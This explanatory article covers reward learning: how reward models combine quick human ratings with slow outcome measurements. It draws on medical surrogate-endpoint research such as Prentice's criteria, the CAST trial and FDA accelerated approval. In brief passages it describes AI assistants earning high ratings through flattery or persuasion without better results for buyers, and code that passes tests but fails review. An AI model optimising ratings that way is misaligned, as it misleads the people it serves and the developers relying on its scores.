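# Combining slow outcome measurements with fast human ratings in reward learning

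## What are ratings and outcomes, and why would a reward model need both?

In reward learning, developers use data to learn how to score an AI system's behaviour, and train the system on those scores. The data are mainly ratings and outcomes. A rating is a person's judgment of an output, made when the system produces it or soon after, such as a shopper giving a chat four stars or a programmer approving a proposed code change. An outcome is the result people care about, measured afterwards, such as whether the shopper still has the product two months later or whether the code still works. Ratings are usually quick and plentiful, but raters make mistakes, and often many raters make the same one. Outcomes measure the goal more directly, but they tend to arrive late and for few cases. S stands for a rating and Y for an outcome. A proxy is any measurement that people optimise or report in place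 of the outcome.

The system being trained is a policy, a rule for choosing outputs. A chatbot's policy takes the conversation so far and produces the next reply. In reinforcement learning, each output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. This takes far more outputs than people could read, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the scores that people would give. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on the method, compares the reward model to the environment in classical reinforcement learning, such as a game that returns points, except that the reward model is learned from human preferences.

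In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's preferences, fit a reward model to them, and optimise a policy against that model. *RENEW* (2026) credits the approach to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, which used comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), research on summarising text then extended it from controlling simulated bodies to language. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences.

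### From comparisons to a score

Most human data for RLHF consist of comparisons. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and marks which one is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert, in *Preference Data*, notes that developers usually reduce even these graded answers to a winner and a loser before training. To turn winners and losers into scores they use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives the two replies scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

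$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all comparisons. Suppose the model gives a score of 1.2 to the reply the rater chose and 0.2 to the other. The gap is 1, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and the loss is 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other reply, the gap would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The size of the gradient with respect to each score is one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice, so it is 2.7 times as large for the less expected choice (0.73 against 0.27). This loss is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, uses exactly this loss to turn a language model with 72 billion parameters into a reward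 model.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2, so a score from such a model has no natural zero and no unit, and a developer cannot tell from it how good a reply is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguity and disagreement about values, and that the formula is useful because it gives a simple loss, despite what it leaves out.

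For a yes-or-no outcome, a model trained on outcomes predicts a probability $p$ of the good result. Its loss on one case is $-\log p$ if the good result happened and $-\log(1-p)$ if it did not. With a prediction of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the buyer keeps the product and 1.61 when the buyer sends it back. Across many cases with a prediction of 0.8, about 80 percent should turn out well, so the number has a meaning that one can check. Lambert points out that each case has its own label and doesn't need to be paired with another. This matters because a rater can look at two replies to one request, but a shopper receives one reply and buys one product, and nobody learns what the other reply would have led to.

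### How the two signals differ

| Case | Rating (S) | Outcome (Y) | Wait for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-failure drug | Patient's answers about symptoms and daily life | Death or a hospital stay | Months to years |
| Code change | Maintainer's review before accepting it | Whether the code lasts without needing repair | Weeks to months |
| Online sale | Shopper's satisfaction with the advice | Whether the buyer keeps the product | About two months |

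Outcomes that take a long time to measure also tend to be few. *Association between treatment-induced changes in the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire* explains that heart failure trials that count deaths and hospital stays need many patients and long follow-up. Medical researchers therefore look for surrogates, which are quicker measures from which to infer a treatment's effect. Outcomes in software are also slow to arrive. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed about 649,000 lines of code for at least five months after projects had accepted them. Among the lines that were later changed, the median time to the change was about 40 days. Most lines were still unchanged at the end, so for these the researchers knew only that no change had happened yet.

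Sometimes the outcome exists but nobody can connect it to the output that caused it. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers. After an assistant had recommended a product, 89 percent of the visits to the store carried no sign of the assistant, and 54 percent followed a web search. Both researchers work at a company, Scrunch AI. They studied assistants outside the store, and a retailer that runs its own assistant can match chats to orders much more easily.

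Both signals are noisy, in different ways. Averages based on few outcomes are unstable, even when the outcome is as clear as death. *Effects of vesnarinone on morbidity and mortality in patients with heart failure* (Feldman, Bristow and colleagues, 1993) reported that taking 60 mg a day of vesnarinone, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, for six months reduced the risk of death by an estimated 62 percent. In a later trial with about 3,800 patients, about 23 percent of those on the same dose died, compared with about 19 percent of those on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Vesnarinone Survival Trial* (2010). The first trial had only a few hundred patients, and probably too few deaths for a stable estimate.

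Ratings vary because people judge the same work differently. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a software project, to review code changes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. The set included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. They worked without their usual automatic checks, which may explain part of the gap, but much of it is probably disagreement over what is good enough.

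Collecting more ratings averages out this kind of noise but not bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Lambert lists several known biases in preference data: raters favour longer answers, certain kinds of formatting, and replies that flatter them or agree with what they already believe. A reward model trained on such ratings learns these biases too.

Outcomes have biases too, because somebody has to decide how to measure them. A later change to a line of code does not necessarily mean the line was bad. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, only about a third of the later commits that altered AI-written code were bug fixes; many of the others improved it or added features. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same team, reanalyzed the data in 88 ways, each based on defensible choices. When the team treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons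 across projects showed that code by Devin, an autonomous coding agent, was changed earlier than human code. Only 3 did when the team accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. Product returns also miss some dissatisfaction, because buyers may not bother to send back a cheap item they dislike.

Ratings and outcomes both vary widely in cost. Thumbs up or down from users are almost free, while professional raters are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with data delivered weekly over about six weeks, and says the buyer often has to discard part of the early batches. Measuring outcomes can be very expensive, as in a mortality trial, or add little cost, as when a shop already keeps a log of returns.

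### Fast does not always mean shallow

A signal's delay and its accuracy are separate properties, so a slower signal is not necessarily nearer the truth than a quick rating. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. It finishes in seconds, needs no human and gives nearly the same result every time. Such automatic pass-or-fail checks are called verifiers, and they have a large role in training models for code and mathematics. A maintainer's review, which is a human judgment, can take weeks. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, measured the time from submission to acceptance in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. From January 2025 to June 2026, the median was 1.04 days for vLLM and 0.62 days for SGLang, but the slowest tenth of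 changes took more than 16.8 and 14.3 days respectively.

Some very fast approvals may involve no judgment. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7 percent of the accepted changes by AI agents were accepted within six minutes. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. A developer who wants to use "accepted" as a rating would benefit from separating the two groups first.

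The quick test is not the more accurate signal either. METR asked the maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes and found that they would not have accepted about half of those that passed the tests, even after allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency. The reasons ranged from poor style to code that did not fix the problem. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so the exact share is weak evidence about newer ones. Tests can also fail good code. OpenAI warns that tests from real projects can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular solution. In METR's sample, only one of 27 problems had a change that the tests rejected but the maintainers found valid.

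### A shopping assistant with 10,400 conversations

In an invented example, a retailer runs an AI shopping assistant and has records of 10,000 conversations that ended in a purchase. Each record includes a satisfaction rating S, from 1 to 5, that the shopper gave at the end of the chat. For another 400 such conversations, the retailer has both the rating and an outcome Y, which is 1 if the buyer had kept the product after 60 days and 0 if not. The retailer picked these 400 at random from the same stream of purchases, which makes them an audit sample, a small random set of cases whose outcomes are used to check or correct the ratings. If the retailer had recorded outcomes only for buyers who contacted customer service, the 400 would not represent the 10,000 well.

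Suppose that 320 of the 400 buyers, or 80 percent, kept the product. The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) gives a roughly similar figure, estimating that 19.3 percent of online sales in the United States would be returned that year. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/400} = 0.02$, so the true share plausibly lies between 76 and 84 percent. If the retailer compared two versions of the assistant with 200 outcomes each, the difference would have to reach about 8 percentage points to stand out from chance. Most real improvements are smaller than that. With 10,000 outcomes, the uncertainty on the overall share would shrink to less than one point either way, but the retailer has that many ratings and only 400 outcomes. The ratings measure average satisfaction very precisely but don't show how satisfaction relates to keeping the product.

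Ratings can be higher without outcomes being better. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 readers choose an e-book through either a search page or a chat with an AI model, and then offered them a dollar to give the book up. The readers who had used the chat reported higher satisfaction, but they were no more confident that the book suited them. Between 30 and 39 percent of readers in every group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The offer came right after the choice, so it is a much weaker test than 60 days with a product, and a small difference could have gone undetected. Still, a retailer that saw only the ratings would have concluded that the chat led people to better books.

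### Where the signals can meet

The retailer can combine its ratings and outcomes by using the 400 outcomes to correct the ratings before it trains the reward model, or by training one model on both kinds of label, with a loss for each. It can also turn outcomes into comparisons. In mathematics, some researchers do this by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one and applying the Bradley-Terry loss. This is harder with purchases because the retailer doesn't have two outcomes for the same request.

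Another option is to keep two separate scores and reward the policy with their sum. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses $R_{\text{env}} + \lambda_H \hat{R}^H_\theta$, where the first term is the reward for the task itself, the second is a learned prediction of human preference, and $\lambda_H$ sets the weight of the second. For the shopping assistant, the sum could be predicted satisfaction plus $w$ times the predicted chance that the buyer keeps the product. Suppose one reply has a predicted satisfaction of 4.5 and a 70 percent chance of keeping, and another has 4.0 and 85 percent. The first gets the higher reward if $w$ is below about 3.3 and the second if $w$ is above it, so the retailer's choice of $w$ affects which kind of reply the assistant learns to give.

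Ratings and outcomes can also be combined later, when deciding whether to release a new version. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran randomised experiments on a large international shopping platform, where a chatbot that answered questions before the purchase raised sales by up to 16.3 percent. They found that neither returns nor customer ratings got worse. This is useful evidence for a release, though they acknowledge that it cannot separate better information from better persuasion. This kind of check is most trustworthy when its outcomes were not used in training. The retailer has only 400 outcomes, so each one it uses to train the reward model leaves one fewer for judging the result.

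## When can a quick measurement stand in for a slow one?

The retailer would save a lot of time if it could compare two versions of its assistant by their ratings alone. Medical researchers have faced the same choice for decades. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, a type whose cells make too much of a growth-promoting protein, it takes about 6 years for a fifth of patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, conclude that a trial could take about half as long if it counted recurrences as well as deaths. A faster measure like this, called a surrogate, is useful only if the treatment's effect on it predicts the effect on survival.

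### Prentice's criteria

In the 1980s researchers often called a measurement a surrogate if it correlated well with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition: a test of whether the treatment has no effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it has no effect on the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write his criteria as four conditions. With $Z$ for the treatment and $f$ for a probability distribution, they are:

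- $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$: the treatment changes the surrogate.
- $f(Y \mid Z) \neq f(Y)$: the treatment changes the outcome.
- $f(Y \mid S) \neq f(Y)$: the surrogate carries information about the outcome.
- $f(Y \mid S, Z) = f(Y \mid S)$: for patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome is independent of the treatment.

The fourth condition is the most important and the hardest to meet. If it holds, the treatment can change the outcome only by changing the surrogate. When both are yes-or-no measurements, this gives

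$$P(Y=1 \mid Z) = p_0 + (p_1 - p_0)\,P(S=1 \mid Z),$$

where $p_1$ is the chance of the outcome among patients with $S=1$ and $p_0$ the chance among the rest. Neither depends on the treatment, so researchers who know both can calculate the effect on the outcome from the effect on the surrogate.

Buyse and Molenberghs tested the criteria on 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease that destroys central vision. The drug interferon-alpha was given to 87 patients and a placebo to 103. The surrogate was the loss of at least two lines on an eye chart after six months, and the outcome was the loss of at least three lines after a year. The drug turned out to be harmful. At six months, 54 percent of the treated patients had lost at least two lines, against 37 percent on placebo. At one year, 54 percent had lost at least three lines, against 38 percent on placebo. Across both groups,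 the outcome occurred in 80 percent of patients with the early loss and 17 percent of those without it, a difference of 63 points. The formula therefore turns the 17-point difference in the surrogate into a predicted difference of $0.63 \times 17 \approx 11$ points in the outcome, while the observed difference was 16.

The missing 5 points could be due to chance or to an effect of the drug that the six-month test did not pick up. Among patients without the early loss, 22.5 percent of the treated group and 14 percent of the placebo group later lost three lines, but each percentage represents only nine patients. The data met all four criteria by the usual significance tests, yet they are also compatible with a direct effect of 20 points in this subgroup. To meet the fourth criterion, researchers have to show that a difference is absent, and a small trial may find no significant difference simply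 because it is small.

Freedman and two co-workers tried to fix this in 1992 by estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. If $\beta$ is the treatment's effect on the outcome and $\beta_S$ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, the proportion explained is $(\beta-\beta_S)/\beta$. In the eye trial, the rough calculation above gives 11/16, or about two thirds. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues showed in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* (2002) that this "proportion" can take any value, including values above one, and that it is unstable when the overall effect is small.

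Prentice also pointed out that a measurement is a surrogate only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. He used breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count advanced cancers instead of deaths, to show how strict the fourth criterion is. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women face the same risk after the diagnosis.

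### Correlation across patients and across trials

A surrogate can predict the outcome of individual patients very well and still give the wrong answer about a treatment. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, show this with two equations. Let $Z$ be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and let $X$ be 1 for a random half of all patients and 0 for the rest. One can think of $X$ as good general health. Then let

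$$S = Z + aX + \varepsilon_S, \qquad Y = -Z + aX + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where the last terms are independent random noise with variance 1. The treatment raises the surrogate by one point in every patient and lowers the outcome by one point in every patient. The correlation between the two is $(a^2-1)/(a^2+5)$, which is 0.94 for $a=10$. Healthy patients do well on both measures and sick patients badly on both, and these differences are far larger than anything the treatment does.

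Molenberghs and colleagues therefore measure two separate things. Individual-level surrogacy is the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome across patients, after adjusting for the treatment and the trial. Trial-level surrogacy needs several randomised trials. In trial $i$, let $\alpha_i$ be the treatment's effect on the surrogate and $\beta_i$ its effect on the outcome. In simplified form, the statisticians fit a line through these pairs,

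$$\beta_i = \theta_0 + \theta_1\alpha_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

and $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is the share of the variation in $\beta_i$ that the line explains. Their full model also uses the level of the surrogate in each trial's control group.

Individual-level surrogacy helps a doctor tell a patient what to expect. The decision to replace the outcome depends on trial-level surrogacy, because researchers running a new trial observe $\alpha$ and have to infer $\beta$. The table gives estimates for several cancers. The lung cancer estimate comes from *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer*, and the rest come from the review by Buyse and colleagues.

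| Cancer | Surrogate | Outcome | Trials | Trial-level $R^2$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operable breast cancer | No cancer left at surgery | Survival without recurrence or similar events | 12 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| Operable lung cancer | No cancer left at surgery | Survival | 12 | 0.10 (up to 0.38) |
| Advanced colorectal, older trials | Time until the cancer grows | Survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
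| Advanced colorectal, later analysis | Time until the cancer grows | Survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |
| Early HER2-positive breast cancer | Time until recurrence or death | Survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

The first row has the sharpest contrast between the two levels. Some patients who receive drugs before breast cancer surgery have no detectable cancer left at the operation (a pathological complete response). Their rate of recurrence and similar events was less than half that of the other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably produce better long-term results. Critics objected that this analysis mixed different tumour types and very different treatments. In the lung cancer trials, complete response rates never differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two arms,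 which also makes a relationship hard to detect. These objections weaken the case that complete response is useless as a surrogate, but they are not evidence that it works. *Pathologic Complete Response and Survival in Rectal Cancer* also found no trial-level relationship in rectal cancer.

The two colorectal rows show that a good surrogate can get worse. In the older trials, patients whose cancer grew had few other drugs available. As more effective later treatments appeared, the time until growth became a weaker predictor of how long patients lived. Proxy drift is this kind of change in how well a measurement tracks the outcome.

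### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known case in which a plausible surrogate failed. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains the reason for treating these beats. The left ventricle contracts before it has filled, so the heart pumps less blood, and a series of such beats can turn into fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that kills within minutes.

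According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), which sponsored the trial, 8 to 15 percent of people who recovered from a heart attack died within a year. About half of these deaths were sudden, presumably from a disturbed heart rhythm, and patients with extra beats were at higher risk. Drugs that suppressed the beats already existed. Earlier trials had not shown that such drugs saved lives, but most were small, and many had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. The institute first ran a pilot study of 500 patients, which showed that a large trial was feasible but was too small to measure an effect on deaths.

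The full trial began enrolling patients in June 1987 at 27 centres. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. Patients went on to the randomised comparison only if they responded well, which NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* defines as a reduction of at least 80 percent in extra beats and at least 90 percent in short runs of them. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the first phase and 1,727 had moved on to the second, in which they received either an active drug or a placebo without knowing which. Of these, 1,455 were in the comparison of encainide and flecainide with placebo. All of them had already shown a large improvement in the surrogate while taking a drug, so the trial tested the surrogate under favourable conditions.

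The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989, after an average follow-up of 10 months. *Preliminary report* (1989) counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo. Patients on the drugs had 33 arrhythmia deaths or non-fatal cardiac arrests, the events the drugs were supposed to prevent, and patients on placebo had 9. In the final analysis, which Journal Watch (1991) summarised, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 percent) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

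The third drug, moricizine, remained in the trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the investigators changed the entry rules to find patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain. They stopped this part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

Extra heartbeats were a sign of danger and the drugs suppressed them, but neither fact showed how the drugs would affect survival. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors went too far in applying the trial's result to many other heart conditions, because the trial had enrolled only people with a previous heart attack.

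### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment raises the surrogate on average, a higher surrogate improves the outcome on average, and the treatment still worsens the outcome. CAST is an example if suppressing extra beats itself benefits patients, which the trial could not establish.

The simplest cause is a direct harmful effect. Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by 10 points and each point adds 0.5 to the outcome. Through the surrogate, the patient gains 5. The treatment also has a toxic effect that the surrogate does not register, and this subtracts 8. The net effect is

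$$0.5 \times 10 - 8 = -3.$$

A second treatment raises the surrogate by only 6 points but has no toxic effect, so it improves the outcome by 3. Researchers who ranked the two treatments by the surrogate would choose the harmful one.

If every drug in a class had the same toxic effect of 8, the line through the trials would be $\beta = 0.5\alpha - 8$. The trial-level $R^2$ would be 1, yet any drug that raised the surrogate by less than 16 points would do harm. Researchers therefore need to know the line's position as well as its fit. Past trials are also a poor guide to a new type of drug, which may have a different direct effect.

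Confounding occurs when some other factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. It makes the surrogate seem to affect the outcome more than it does. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, who work at Netflix, give the example of free time in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024). Subscribers with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscription, so a simple prediction overstates how much an extra hour of viewing improves retention. If a new feature increases viewing but also annoys people a little, the company may expect retention to rise when it will fall.

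Comparing subscribers with equal viewing does not solve this problem. Suppose the new feature makes everyone watch more. Among people who watched ten hours, those with the feature tend to have less free time than those without it, because the feature accounts for some of their viewing. They are therefore more likely to cancel. Cancellations depend on the feature even among people with equal viewing, so Prentice's fourth criterion fails, although the feature here affects cancellations only through viewing.

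The paradox can also arise when a treatment affects people differently. Suppose half the patients gain 12 points on the surrogate and each point adds 0.1 to their outcome, while the other half lose 2 points and each point adds 1. The average surrogate rises by 5 points, but the first half gain 1.2 on the outcome and the second half lose 2, for an average loss of 0.4. This happens even though a higher surrogate is good for every patient and the treatment changes the outcome only through the surrogate. *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (2015) notes that the paradox remains possible under several of the standard criteria for surrogates, including one that rules out direct effects. The same paradox occurs in online experiments when a change raises early engagement but lowers later retention.

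Another cause, which Buyse and colleagues consider arguably the most important in cancer trials, is that doctors react to the surrogate result. A patient who still has cancer at surgery may receive stronger treatment afterwards. If that treatment works, a drug with few complete responses can end up with the same survival as a drug with many, even when the surrogate lies fully on the causal path.

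### Accelerated approval

Regulators sometimes accept a surrogate before anyone has shown that it meets these standards. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had an accelerated approval pathway for serious conditions that lack good treatments. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains that a surrogate must be "known to predict" clinical benefit for full approval, but only "reasonably likely" to predict it for accelerated approval. After accelerated approval, the company has to run a further study to confirm the benefit. The FDA accepts complete response in breast cancer for accelerated approval but not for full approval, because nobody has established the trial-level relationship.

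More than 80 percent of accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs. Two recent studies followed what happened to these approvals, counting each approved use of a drug separately. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers approvals from 2012 to 2020. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) covers the 161 of 230 accelerated cancer approvals since 1992 that relied on trials without a control group.

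| Status | Naci and colleagues, November 2024 | Du and colleagues, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 51 (57%) | 71 (44%) |
| Still awaiting confirmation | 23 (26%) | 67 (42%) |
| Withdrawn | 16 (18%) | 23 (14%) |
| Total | 90 | 161 |

In both studies, about three quarters of the approvals with a final decision ended in conversion, but conversion does not mean that the drug extended life. Of the 51 conversions that Naci and colleagues counted, 25 had evidence of longer survival, and for the other 26 the FDA again relied on surrogate endpoints. Of all 90 approvals, 27 had shown a survival benefit, 30 had shown none in randomised trials, and 33 had an unknown effect on survival.

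The argument for early approval is that waiting also causes deaths. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports a median of 2.15 years between accelerated and regular approval for drugs that did extend survival. Many people with advanced cancer would not have lived that long. Naci and colleagues used a model based on trial results to estimate that early access gave patients in Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, about 76,000 additional years of life by the end of 2022. The estimate could be too low because it counts no gain for drugs without survival data. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports better outcomes in routine care for most of the drugs studied. However, patients in routine care who get a new drug may differ from those who do not. Three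 of the paper's four authors also work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs.

The case against is mainly that these gains were uneven. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the added years. Of about 179,000 Medicare patients who received a drug early, 45 percent took one with a proven survival benefit for their disease, and 17 percent took one for a use that the company later withdrew. By the model's estimate, four approvals shortened patients' lives. Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, compared with a conventional American limit of $100,000 to $150,000. Drugs can also have benefits that survival figures don't measure, such as relief of symptoms.

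Faster confirmation would reduce the cost of mistaken early approvals. When Naci and colleagues limited early access in their model to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life fell to about $179,000. Drugs without a survival benefit took a median of 3.70 years to reach regular approval, longer than drugs with one, so patients had more time to use the less valuable drugs. The evidence best supports early approval when it is temporary, a trial of the real outcome is already under way, and the drug is withdrawn promptly if it fails.

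The FDA still grants accelerated approval, though it has turned some applicants away. In September 2026, it approved an iberdomide combination for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow (The Cancer Letter, *FDA grants accelerated approval to iberdomide combination for MM*, 2026). That same month, Merck and Daiichi withdrew a lung cancer application because the agency considered their data insufficient for accelerated approval (Taylor, *Merck, Daiichi pull lung cancer filing after FDA pushback deals another blow*, 2026). In November, the agency rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug that had initially failed to extend survival (Gardner, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*, 2026).

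### The policy as the treatment

The medical terms carry over to reward learning if one treats the policy as the treatment and the rating as the surrogate.

| Medicine | Reward learning | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment ($Z$) | Policy | New version or old version |
| Surrogate ($S$) | Rating | Stars at the end of the chat |
| Outcome ($Y$) | Outcome | Buyer keeps the product for 60 days |
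| Individual-level surrogacy | Link between rating and outcome across outputs | Do buyers keep more products after five-star chats? |
| Trial-level surrogacy | Link between effects on ratings and on outcomes across policy changes | Do new versions that earn more stars also lead to fewer returns? |
| Direct effect | Effect on the outcome that the rating misses | Flattering advice that sells the wrong size |

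Under Prentice's fourth criterion, buyers must keep the product equally often after a five-star chat, whichever version produced the chat. The retailer can check this, but a few hundred outcomes are not enough to tell. Suppose buyers kept 88 of 100 products after five-star chats with the old version and 80 of 100 after five-star chats with the new one. The difference is 8 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −2 to 18. The new version might be getting five-star ratings for something that doesn't help the buyer, or the gap might be due to chance. The retailer could also add other early signals, such as a buyer's question to customer service, and combine them into a surrogate index, which is a single prediction of the outcome.

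A policy often has to decide whom to treat as well as how. Xu and colleagues show that a surrogate can get the direction of every effect right and still lead to a bad choice when resources are limited. Suppose the retailer can offer a call with a human adviser to half its shoppers. The call would raise the rating by 5 points and the outcome by 1 for half of them, and would raise both by 3 for the rest. Although the call helps everyone on both measures, a policy trained on ratings would give every call to the first group, and the outcome would improve by only 1 per call. Choosing shoppers at random would improve it by an average of 2, and choosing them by the outcome would improve it by 3.

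If the retailer's 400 audited chats all come from one version of the assistant, they can show only individual-level surrogacy. To estimate trial-level surrogacy, the retailer would need ratings and outcomes from a series of past comparisons between versions. With 200 outcomes per version, as in the earlier calculation, chance can shift each measured difference in outcomes by up to about 8 points. A dozen such comparisons would use 4,800 outcomes, and if the real differences between versions were only 2 or 3 points, the retailer would still struggle to tell whether they were related to the differences in ratings.

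## How well do people's immediate ratings predict what happens later?

Few studies record both what people think of some help and its later results. These studies cover programming, medicine, personal advice and teaching. In most of them, people overrated the help relative to its later results, by varying amounts, but in one medical study they underrated it.

### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 programmers. They supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most of the programmers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

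| Source of the figure | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

By these figures, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 80. The developers also reported the measured times themselves, but to record how long a task took, they had to remember only that task. To judge whether AI saved time, they also had to imagine how long the same task would have taken without it, and that is where they went wrong. A shopper who rates a chat also has to imagine what would have happened without it.

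The interval for the slowdown in the first trial only just excludes zero, and the trial covered a small group of experts on mature projects. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers these figures unreliable because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore poor evidence about newer tools, but it is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether something helps or hinders their own work.

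The developers' forecasts did contain some information. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the later data, estimated a speed-up of 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6 percent across all tasks. These rough estimates suggest that people's judgments can help to rank cases even when they are too high or too low on average.

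### Better-rated care and patients' recovery

The developers were judging their own work. Independent experts might do better, and two studies of the same medical tool allow a comparison. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians graded the written records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

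The panel found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in visits with AI Consult. Every clinician who used the tool and answered a survey said it had improved their care. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said by phone that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.23$), and Penda got answers from fewer than 40 percent of the patients. OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, funded the study and employs several of its authors.

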